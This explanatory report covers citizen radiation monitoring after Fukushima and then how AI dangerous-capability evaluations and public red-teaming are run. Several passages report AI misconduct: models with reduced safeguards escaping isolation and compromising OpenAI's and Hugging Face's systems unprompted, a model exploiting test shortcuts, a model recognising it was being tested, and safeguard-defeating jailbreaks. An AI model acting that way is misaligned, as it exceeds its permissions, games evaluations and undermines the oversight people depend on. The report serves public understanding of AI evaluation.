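In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and radioactive material spread over a wide area. People wanted to know the radiation level on their own street, but until June the authorities in Tokyo were measuring it at a single site in a city of 13 million. Some began taking their own readings. One citizens' group in Fukushima, the Fukushima Conference for Recovery from the Nuclear-Earthquake Disaster, issued its results before the end of March in *Measurement of radiation level in Fukushima* (2011).

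The largest effort was Safecast, a volunteer organisation that Sean Bonner, Joi Ito and Pieter Franken helped found in the weeks after the Fukushima accident. Its members include Sadamaru Okano, a Buddhist priest who had lost faith in the government and hung a counter under his temple roof (Hussein, *'Citizen scientists' track radiation seven years after Fukushima*, 2018). Another volunteer, Joe Moross, looked for streets near Tokyo that he hadn't yet driven, so people could find the reading outside their own house (The World, *Japanese citizen radiation tracking program goes big time, spawns US branch*, 2013). In *The Safecast Report*, Brown, Franken and colleagues (2017) estimate that about 3,000 volunteers had contributed data. By August 2017 they had recorded more than 75 million measurements and covered almost every major road in Japan. A few enthusiasts took many of these readings,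 with 12 of the more than 1,000 upload accounts each logging over a million.

Most of the volunteers used a kit called the bGeigie Nano, which straps to a car window. It contains a Geiger-Müller tube, a sealed tube of gas with a high voltage across it. When radiation knocks electrons loose inside the tube, the gas briefly conducts electricity and the device counts one pulse. Every five seconds it saves the pulse count, the time and its position.

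The software converts counts into a dose rate by dividing by a fixed number. *Response of the bGeigie Nano and CzechRad Monitors to Secondary Cosmic Radiation* (Kuča, Helebrant and Bossew, 2024) gives this number as 334 counts per minute for each microsievert per hour. A counter that records 36 pulses in a minute therefore shows 36 ÷ 334, or about 0.11 microsieverts per hour. This is close to the normal background level of around 0.1 that Japan's Ministry of the Environment gives.

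At that level the device records about three pulses in five seconds, too few for a reliable reading. Atoms decay at random, so the count varies from one reading to the next even when the radiation is steady. If the average count is *N*, the typical variation is √*N*, so the relative error is 1 ÷ √*N*, or 58% for an average of three. With that average, about one reading in 20 would be zero, and about one in 12 would be six or more, at least double the true level. A resident who saw one of those high readings might reasonably be alarmed, even though the radiation had not changed.

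A hundred such readings contain about 300 counts, which reduces the error to 6%. Safecast's map averages 12 readings, or one minute of data, which gives about 36 counts and an error of 17%. But a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers nearly 700 metres in a minute, so a longer average is less precise about where the radiation is. To measure both the level and the location more precisely, a volunteer has to park for several minutes, or several volunteers have to drive the same road. Single readings are also more precise where radiation is higher. At 3.5 microsieverts per hour, the tube records about 97 pulses in five seconds, and a single reading has an error of about 10%.

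Averaging repeated readings also improved accuracy in tests of a different handheld meter. At about 0.5 microsieverts per hour, single readings could be off by 30%, but the average of five readings over ten minutes was within 3%, according to *Radioactive contamination survey for 12 years in Kashiwa City, Chiba Prefecture, Japan* (2023).

Taking more readings can't correct an error that affects every reading in the same way. Safecast's *About Calibration and the bGeigie Nano* says the device is accurate to within 15% and that human error is usually a bigger problem than the hardware. But Kuča and colleagues, who have worked with the counters, say the calibration isn't very well documented. In one laboratory test, the counter recorded at least 50% more pulses when it faced a narrow beam of radiation than when it was side-on. Outdoors, the radiation comes from a wide area of ground, so direction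 matters less, but a volunteer who mounts the counter differently from everyone else may still get different results.

### Comparisons with official surveys

Soon after the accident, the US Department of Energy measured radiation over Fukushima from the air. *Validating Safecast data by comparisons to a U. S. Department of Energy* (Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues, 2017) compared those measurements with Safecast readings from the same period. The two sets were highly correlated, although the official values were generally higher. The researchers concluded that the correlation alone made Safecast a workable source for detecting fallout in an emergency.

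Nursal, Okuda and Yamada (2016), in *Potential of Crowdsourcing Approach on Monitoring Radioactivity in Fukushima Prefecture*, made a closer comparison, because the official survey also used detectors in cars. They divided the prefecture into 100-metre squares and, for each of seven periods between June 2011 and December 2013, averaged each group's readings in the squares both had visited. The two sets of readings again correlated well, but for each increase of one microsievert per hour in the official readings, the volunteers' readings rose by only 0.38 to 0.70.

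The researchers suspected that the car's body and the counter's steel backing had blocked some of the radiation. Snow on the ground also blocks radiation, and the official data included a correction for it while Safecast's did not. The results fit the snow explanation, since the figure was between 0.65 and 0.70 in the three surveys from the warmer months and between 0.38 and 0.56 in the four from winter and early spring.

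A high correlation doesn't by itself show that the volunteers' readings were accurate, because a counter that always showed half the true level would correlate perfectly with a correct one. The volunteers' data could still show which of two streets had more radiation and whether levels were falling. Over the whole period, the official readings fell by 61% and the volunteers' by 72%. But someone who compared Safecast's numbers directly with a safety limit might have decided that a place was safe when it wasn't.

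Researchers disagree about the direction of the error. In a 2018 paper, Guido Cervone and Carolynne Hultquist, two of the researchers who had compared Safecast with the aerial survey, concluded that Safecast's standard conversion made its readings too high. They argued that a fixed conversion ignores the changing mix of two forms of caesium in the fallout, one of which decays much faster than the other. Safecast published a detailed rebuttal, saying the paper was flawed because of several crucial misunderstandings. At least part of this dispute is about how to turn counts into microsieverts. Safecast stores the raw counts, so anyone who prefers a different conversion can apply it to the old data.

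The official figures were also imperfect. *State-of-the-Art Mobile Radiation Detection Systems for Different Scenarios* reports that crewed aircraft had to stay above 150 metres, which limited how much local detail their instruments could pick out. In some places the official aerial and ground readings differed by about a factor of two, in either direction (*Relationship between environmental radiation and radioactivity and childhood thyroid cancer*). If a volunteer finds a contaminated gutter in an area that looks clean from the air, both readings may be right, because one covers a few square metres and the other is an average over a much larger area. In that case, the volunteer's reading adds detail that the official map couldn't show, but doesn't correct the map.

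Volunteers were also quick to collect data. In the 2011 periods that Nursal and colleagues studied, volunteers took more readings in Fukushima than the official car survey did, though their numbers dropped in later years. Both the volunteers and the official survey took few readings in forests, where much of the contamination had collected. A Safecast founder told Hussein in 2018 that the group's data had mostly corroborated the official measurements. But many nuclear researchers were still reluctant to use the group's data nine years after the accident, according to Discover's *Residents Rallied to Measure Radiation After Fukushima*.

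### Radium under a Tokyo house

A simple Geiger counter counts pulses but doesn't measure the energy of the radiation that causes them, so it can't identify which isotope, or form of an element, is decaying. Its reading also includes radiation from the ground, cosmic rays and traces of radioactivity in the device. Safecast converts pulse counts to dose rates using a setting for caesium-137, one of the main contaminants from Fukushima, so the dose rates are less reliable for other sources.

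In October 2011, parents checking for radiation in Setagaya, a district of Tokyo, asked for further tests. The local council found a roadside spot with a higher level than in an evacuation area about 25 miles from the Fukushima plant (Fox News' *Radiation hotspot linked to bottles in Tokyo house*). Local media widely suspected fallout, but investigators found a rotting wooden box of glass bottles under the floorboards of an empty house nearby, where the level was above 30 microsieverts per hour. The bottles held radium-226, which doesn't come from splitting uranium in a reactor. It had probably been stored there for years, for use in luminous paint (Naharnet's *Old Radium Bottles Blamed for Tokyo Radiation*).

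The parents found a real hazard that officials had missed, but neither they nor the journalists could tell from the counter that it had nothing to do with Fukushima. Only officials had the equipment to identify the isotope and the authority to look under a stranger's floor, and it took both to find that out.

### The Date City badges

A resident's radiation dose differs from the dose rate on their street because people move around and walls block some of the radiation. The Japanese government estimated doses by assuming that a person spends eight hours a day outdoors and 16 hours in a wooden house, where the level is 40% of that outside. It therefore subtracted the natural background from the outdoor dose rate and multiplied the result by 0.6, which is (8 + 16 × 0.4) ÷ 24. Makoto Miyazaki of Fukushima Medical University and Ryugo Hayano, a physicist at the University of Tokyo, tested that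 assumption with measurements from people in Date, a city about 50 to 60 kilometres from the plant.

The city issued the badges that recorded the doses, first to children and pregnant women in August 2011, and a year later to almost all of its roughly 65,000 residents. Residents returned them every three months for analysis (Fukushima InFORM's *Fukushima residents exposed to far less radiation than thought* (2017)). Residents had started measuring radiation and cleaning up schools on their own soon after the accident, but in the badge programme they were subjects, and the city and the researchers decided what to do with the results.

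The city gave the researchers data on about 59,000 people, 27,000 of whom had not consented to the research, according to a newspaper report quoted in Retraction Watch's *Journal flags papers about radiation exposure following Fukushima disaster* (2019). A city inquiry confirmed in 2020 that some people's data had been used without consent, and that July the *Journal of Radiological Protection* retracted both of Miyazaki and Hayano's papers. According to the retraction notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Fallout over Fukushima fallout papers continues as two are retracted* (2020), the publisher believed the researchers didn't know about the problem. Tanimoto, Hamaoka and colleagues reply in *The mishandling of scientifically flawed articles about radiation exposure* that the data files had a column showing who had consented.

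The retracted figure comes from *Individual External Dose Monitoring of All Citizens of Date City* (Miyazaki and Hayano, 2016), which compared each person's badge reading with the dose rate that government aircraft had measured near their home. It found that people typically received 0.15 times that rate. If this is right, the government's factor of 0.6 overstated a typical resident's dose fourfold. Where the level is one microsievert per hour above background, the official formula gives about 5.3 millisieverts a year and the badge result gives about 1.3.

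A lack of consent doesn't make a measurement wrong, but critics found other faults. Many residents reportedly left their badges at home. Some had moved out of the area while still registered at their old address. Tanimoto and colleagues point to graphs that show more extreme values than the number of participants allowed, and to results for three months for which the city had no record of supplying data. Some of these critics have taken fees for articles about the case, and one belongs to a group that campaigns against nuclear power. But readers can check several of these points against the published graphs.

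Miyazaki and Hayano had acknowledged that they didn't know who wore the badge properly. They argued that this made little difference, because a study of about 100 people who carried dosimeters and location trackers under strict instructions had found a similar ratio of about 0.2. Hamaoka (2020), in *Problems in Airborne Dose ‒ Individual Dose Conversion Studies*, doubts that kind of study too. The participants weren't a random sample, and for 26 of the 142 people in one data set, the hourly dose tended to fall when the dose rate around them rose, which suggests a fault in the measurements. So some independent evidence indicates that the official formula overstates a typical person's dose, but the fourfold figure isn't reliable.

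Even a correct average wouldn't settle which factor the government should use. Hamaoka argues that radiation protection should be based on people near the top of the range, such as those who work outdoors, rather than the person in the middle. In the retracted paper's figures, one resident in ten had a ratio above 0.31, and one in a hundred above 0.56. A factor of 0.6 is therefore too high for most people, but sensible if an official wants to protect nearly everyone. Whether to use a typical factor or a protective one is a value judgement, and the people who wore the badges had an obvious interest in it.

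A smaller factor would also justify less decontamination. The mayor had asked for the study, and Miyazaki was an adviser to the city. Hayano sent early results to the head of Japan's nuclear regulator before the papers came out. Tanimoto and colleagues say that the mayor later used the findings to suggest that much of Date needed no decontamination. The second paper reported no clear effect of decontamination on residents' doses, although Hayano's earlier slides had shown a reduction of about 60% in the worst-affected zone. Hayano also admitted that the second paper treated a monthly dose as three months' exposure, so the published doses were too low.

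Local residents raised the problem of consent. One of them filed complaints with both universities, which investigated and found no research misconduct. Another supporter of the critics, Akemi Shima, obtained city documents through freedom of information requests. This work required no radiation counter, and it exposed problems in published figures that had already reached the national regulator. The scientists who wrote to the journal about the errors relied partly on the documents Shima obtained.

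### What officials changed

In 2012 and 2013, Safecast volunteers worked with the Fukushima cities of Minamisoma, Koriyama and Tamura to survey radiation road by road. Brown and colleagues say the cities welcomed independent data to supplement the government's. In the Czech Republic, the national radiation protection authority adopted the bGeigie Nano for a programme that equips schools and members of the public, and replaced it with an improved version in 2023. These officials accepted that lay people could collect useful readings, which Louisiana's law on air monitoring makes difficult. But they added the volunteers' data to their own, and there is no well-documented case in which Safecast's readings led the Japanese government to correct an official figure.

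The clearest official response to a volunteer's reading came in Setagaya. As with the Norco leak, a rough reading was enough to bring officials out to take their own. To correct an official map, the parents would have needed much better equipment.

Parents in Fukushima won a bigger change by arguing about the limit itself. In April 2011 the education ministry allowed children to use school grounds with radiation levels of up to 3.8 microsieverts per hour. With the government's factor of 0.6, that comes to 20 millisieverts a year, the level at which the government was recommending evacuation elsewhere. Parents and citizens' groups protested, and on 27 May the ministry said it intended to keep the dose at school to one millisievert for that school year. FoE Japan's *Emergency Petition to Protect the Children of Fukushima* (2011) objected that the new figure left out radiation children received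 outside school. The parents didn't need more accurate instruments than the ministry's, because they were disputing how much radiation a child should have to accept.

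## Who designs AI dangerous-capability evaluations today, and what must they judge?

The parents in Fukushima objected to a specific number, but the threshold in an AI evaluation is often a sentence in a company's policy. Readers can't tell whether a result meets that threshold unless they know how the evaluators set up the test. Three groups make most of the decisions about setup: the companies that develop the models, government institutes, and third-party evaluators, some of which work for a fee.

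A test from December 2026 shows what evaluation designers have to decide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and tested whether three OpenAI models could break into it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models in the title broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

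### The threat model and the tasks

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model could break into a business network by itself when the designers had not deliberately planted a way in. The threat model is therefore an attacker who gives a model a goal and leaves it to work. It excludes a criminal who works alongside the model, and it covers only one kind of victim. Someone more worried about fraud against elderly people, or about a hospital with old computers, would have designed a different test.

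According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's defences. The fictional company does commercially sensitive research. Each model received a connection to the network and one objective, to gain administrative control of the computers in the research section, and had to work out how to do it.

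AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, was a smaller and weakly defended network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. A fixed series of steps lets evaluators see how far a model got even when it fails, but the model only has to find a route the designers planted. Zero Energy is closer to a real attack in that respect, although its designers could not know in advance how hard it would be.

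Different tasks can give a different impression of the same model. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the three lower categories, so the labels were a poor guide to how often that model succeeded. A reader who saw only AISI's result would probably think GPT-6 Astra could break into almost any system, but Irregular's results show limits.

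### Effort and budget

The amount of computing that evaluators allow can change a model's score considerably. OpenAI notes in its playbook for outside evaluators that AISI raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million tokens, at least half of them would have ended before the model got in. With a cap of 10 million, AISI might well have reported that the network was secure. Whoever sets the budget therefore assumes something about how much an attacker would spend.

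OpenAI recommends that evaluators also report the expected cost of a success, the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An attack that costs $168 per attempt and works one time in five would cost about $840 per success. Many criminals could afford that, so a low success rate isn't reassuring unless attempts are expensive or the attacker has only one chance.

A high score can mislead too. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had sometimes exploited a shortcut in the test instead of doing the work. When they stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell by more than half, to about six hours. The result depended on METR's judgment of which successes were genuine.

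A model might also do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, another evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead to restrictions, and it still answered correctly. But in 52% of these cases, its written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its behaviour, compared with none of the ordinary versions. The correct answers are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence of how a model would behave when it saw no sign of a test.

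### Safeguards, defenders and starting access

AISI tested versions of the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do but overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them. This is sensible for a capability test because safeguards can fail. When AISI examined the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts found one method that defeated them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

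But testing without full safeguards carries its own risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber evaluations in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Test conditions can therefore affect people outside the laboratory, as well as the accuracy of the result.

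Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to detect and respond to an intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed more than 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra more than 42, which would have given an alert team plenty of time to notice the intrusion. A firm with nobody watching over the weekend would have been much less likely to notice it.

A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The runs therefore show that, with that access, the models could work out for themselves how to take control of the research section, but not that either model could have got through every layer from the outside.

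Zorz lists other ways the simulation differed from a real company. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old equipment. Cloud services might have made the attack harder, while careless users and neglected machines would probably have made it easier. AISI also thinks that better supporting tools for the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. A large bank with a night-time security team can reasonably worry less about this test than a small manufacturer.

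### The comparison group

GPT-5.6 Sol served as the control. Its failures ease some doubts about the set-up, because the older model should have got in too if the extra access had made the network trivially easy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 independent runs in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably above 78%.

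Comparing two models shows how fast their abilities are improving, but not how much a criminal would gain from using one, which AISI did not measure. An uplift study would measure that gain, but the result would depend on who took part. A skilled attacker might mainly gain speed, while a beginner might gain the ability to attack at all. Evaluators would have to decide how skilled the participants should be, much as AIDS researchers had to decide which patients to admit to a trial.

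### The threshold and the decision

OpenAI sets its own thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

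Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second part of that definition. Somebody still has to decide whether a network with no security team is "hardened", and whether an attack that began with extra access is complete. AISI describes the results as evidence of a rapid advance in cyber ability since April 2026, but that doesn't settle either question. Irregular's tests on real systems are closer to the first part, and the failures on its Elite challenges suggest that GPT-6 Astra's abilities there still had limits. Somebody must also decide how many systems count as "many", because test results can't determine that.

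OpenAI had to act before this evidence existed. While Astra was still in preparation, the company said the preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it increased its testing of safeguards and security. Under this approach, the company has to show that a model is below the threshold. That makes a missed danger less likely but a false alarm more likely, the same trade-off that toxicologists faced when they classified doubtful growths in rats' livers. Stricter safeguards can also block requests from people who use AI for legitimate security work.

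OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in the company's own test to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still succeeded. Engineers can measure that rate and explain how an attacker might exploit it, but whether it is low enough depends on how much harm a success could do and how much people value the product.

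In this case OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether the model might have reached it and chose the safeguards. AISI designed an independent test but could not block a release. Its access depends on cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

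Specialists also disagree about whether companies could use a single measurement to decide when to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

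Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Evaluators take a passage of *N* tokens and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each actual next token. The perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*). If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A better model has a lower score, and a perfect one would score 1.

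Evaluators can calculate perplexity with little compute and without giving a model any dangerous task. It also still distinguishes between models that have all passed the harder tests. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says that OpenAI published its models' past scores to help create a common measure, and that it wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. The company argues that a developer that slows down alone can lose ground to competitors, so shared limits would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, but it left open where those limits should be.

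Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, can make the model much better at long tasks, such as breaking into a network, without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable.

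Perplexity is a surrogate marker, and it could mislead as CD4 counts did in the Concorde trial. Lower perplexity has generally accompanied greater ability, but a new training method could make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity much. OpenAI's plan to combine perplexity with other tests partly answers this objection. Those tests would have to catch the cases that perplexity missed, so someone would still have to choose their tasks, budgets and thresholds.

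Both companies also have a stake in the answer, because a perplexity-based limit would affect them differently if their training methods differ. Neither proposal includes a way for someone outside the industry to object to the chosen limit.

### Outside assessors

Companies usually bring in outsiders to check their evaluations rather than to set the threshold. OpenAI describes three forms of this work: running independent tests, reviewing the company's methods, and using knowledge of a subject to probe a model directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by specialists from many organisations, argues for more rigorous outside assessment that also covers companies' safety and security practices.

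According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors on 22 September 2026. They consist of four areas of work and seven principles. One area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It has to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the safety case and whether staff followed its conditions. Another is safeguards, including whether they stop a model from making people more capable in biology or cyberattacks.

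OpenAI wrote that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and identify risks it had missed. This could give outsiders some influence over the threat model, the earliest and least visible choice in an evaluation. But OpenAI expects to divide the work among assessors by expertise. Companies would also get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions. Both rules make sense because a report on an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker, but they could also delay or obscure a finding that was merely embarrassing.

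The timing of an assessment also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do that work, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the incident is good evidence for its point about timing.

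### Evaluators' independence

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Most of their work concerns whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't, rather than dangerous capabilities. But the terms of the agreements show how much control a company can keep over an outside assessment.

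Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI supplies computing power and equipment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It may ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. Transluce can also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

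Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a team of six from Apollo works inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the pilot's terms. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

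Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilot does fall short of Altman's promise, as the critics say, but it gives outsiders access to unreleased models and training records they would not otherwise have seen.

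An assessor can have a financial conflict of interest even if it isn't paid a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The possibility of being bought could discourage an assessor from publishing harsh findings, although Goodfire's refusal is some evidence against that in this case. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

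Employees' willingness to talk became a bigger concern in October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

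Korbak was the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and the public accounts don't establish whether its investigation was fair. But an employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may now tell an evaluator less.

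Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, which removes one source of pressure. But they still depend on developers for access to models, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement. An institute that wants to test a company's next model therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Legal requirements and the public

The August 2026 US federal framework for cyber testing is also voluntary, so officials and members of the public can't use it to require a test.

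State laws do impose duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time. It will also be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

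These laws give the public more information, but none of the three gives lay people a role in choosing the threat model, the tasks or the threshold. California's law requires a developer to publicly describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer still chooses them. The law also gives members of the public a way to report incidents after something has gone wrong.

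OpenAI's principles for assessors don't either, since they assign the work by expertise. Some organisations have held public red-teaming exercises, but probing a model for faults is different from deciding what an evaluation should measure. In its policy paper on "democratic governance", OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Voters have some influence over these institutions through the governments they elect, but they had no direct part in AISI's decision to test an attack on a company's research network or OpenAI's decision about which result would count as Critical.

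## What has public involvement in AI testing achieved so far?

Since 2023 thousands of people have taken part in public tests of AI models, mostly at events where they tried to make a model misbehave. Users have also complained about models after their release, and at least once their complaints got a quicker result than any of the events.

### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

The largest event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They included 220 students from 18 states, whom one of the organisers had flown in. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. One task was to make a model claim to hold a professional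 qualification, such as a therapist's licence.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary of the results. Participants produced more than 17,000 conversations about factual errors, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. The most successful tricks resembled ordinary use. When people asked for a story or spoke as if they were an authority, the model often went along with them even when they were wrong. The organisers concluded that people could get false answers by accident. Security specialists looking for sophisticated attacks might easily have missed this risk.

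The contest was less useful for measuring how often models fail, because every participant was trying to make them fail. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* notes that the organisers didn't claim to settle that question. The data also couldn't show which company had the safest model, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others products with extra filters, and the records didn't identify which company's model had given each answer.

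Participants in the contest decided what to type, which is a small part of the test conditions. The organisers had already chosen the harms to test for, based on a White House document about AI and people's rights, and had designed the contest with companies, government and civil society groups. They later released the data, which developers can use to test new models. But there is no well-documented case of a company changing a particular model because of the contest.

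### Images, elections and Greenwood

Adversarial Nibbler, an online contest that began in July 2023, gave participants more influence over how harm was measured. They looked for innocent-sounding requests that made an image generator produce something harmful, and then labelled the harm. Jessica Quaye and her fellow organisers reported in 2024 that the contest had collected more than 10,000 pairs of requests and images, about 1,500 of which people had labelled in detail. Automated safety checks had passed 14% of the images that people considered harmful. The participants' labels therefore exposed errors in developers' usual way of measuring harm, but the contest mainly produced a dataset, which developers could use or ignore.

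In January 2024, the AI Democracy Project asked election officials and other specialists to judge how five leading models answered questions that voters might ask. They rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Most of the officials were not AI experts, but they knew their own states' voting rules far better than an AI engineer would. They decided what counted as a wrong or harmful answer, so they influenced both the measurement and the threshold. Anthropic said it would direct American users to up-to-date voting information, but it had announced that plan before the results came out.

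In February 2024 a community group and one of the DEF CON organisers held an event in Greenwood, a historic Black business district in Tulsa, Oklahoma. They called it "purple-teaming", a term that combines the red team, which attacks a system, and the blue team, which defends it. Participants looked for faults and explored how AI might be useful in areas of life that mattered to Black residents. This gave them some say over which harms and benefits to examine. But the event was mainly educational, and no change to a model, a standard test or a rule has been traced to it.

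### Bounties for flaws

DEF CON's organisers changed the format in 2024. Participants now had to report flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off failures in several, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They compared the behaviour of the model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, with its model card, which CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* likens to a nutrition label. The organisers knew that the model couldn't live up to some of the card's claims.

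In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report that 495 participants submitted 200 reports in two days. A panel from the institute and a partner organisation decided which reports justified changing the model card, and paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed one bad answer without showing a pattern. This standard was reasonable because a single example is weak evidence of how often a model gives harmful answers. If a model gives one 1% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

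The panel also changed its rules in response to the participants. It introduced $50 prizes for single examples to keep people interested, then stopped awarding them for "jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards, because people could produce so many. Both the original rule and the later restriction frustrated one security engineer. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350. He had learned what the panel would accept as evidence, much as AIDS activists learned to argue about trial protocols, although his background gave him a big advantage over most members of the public.

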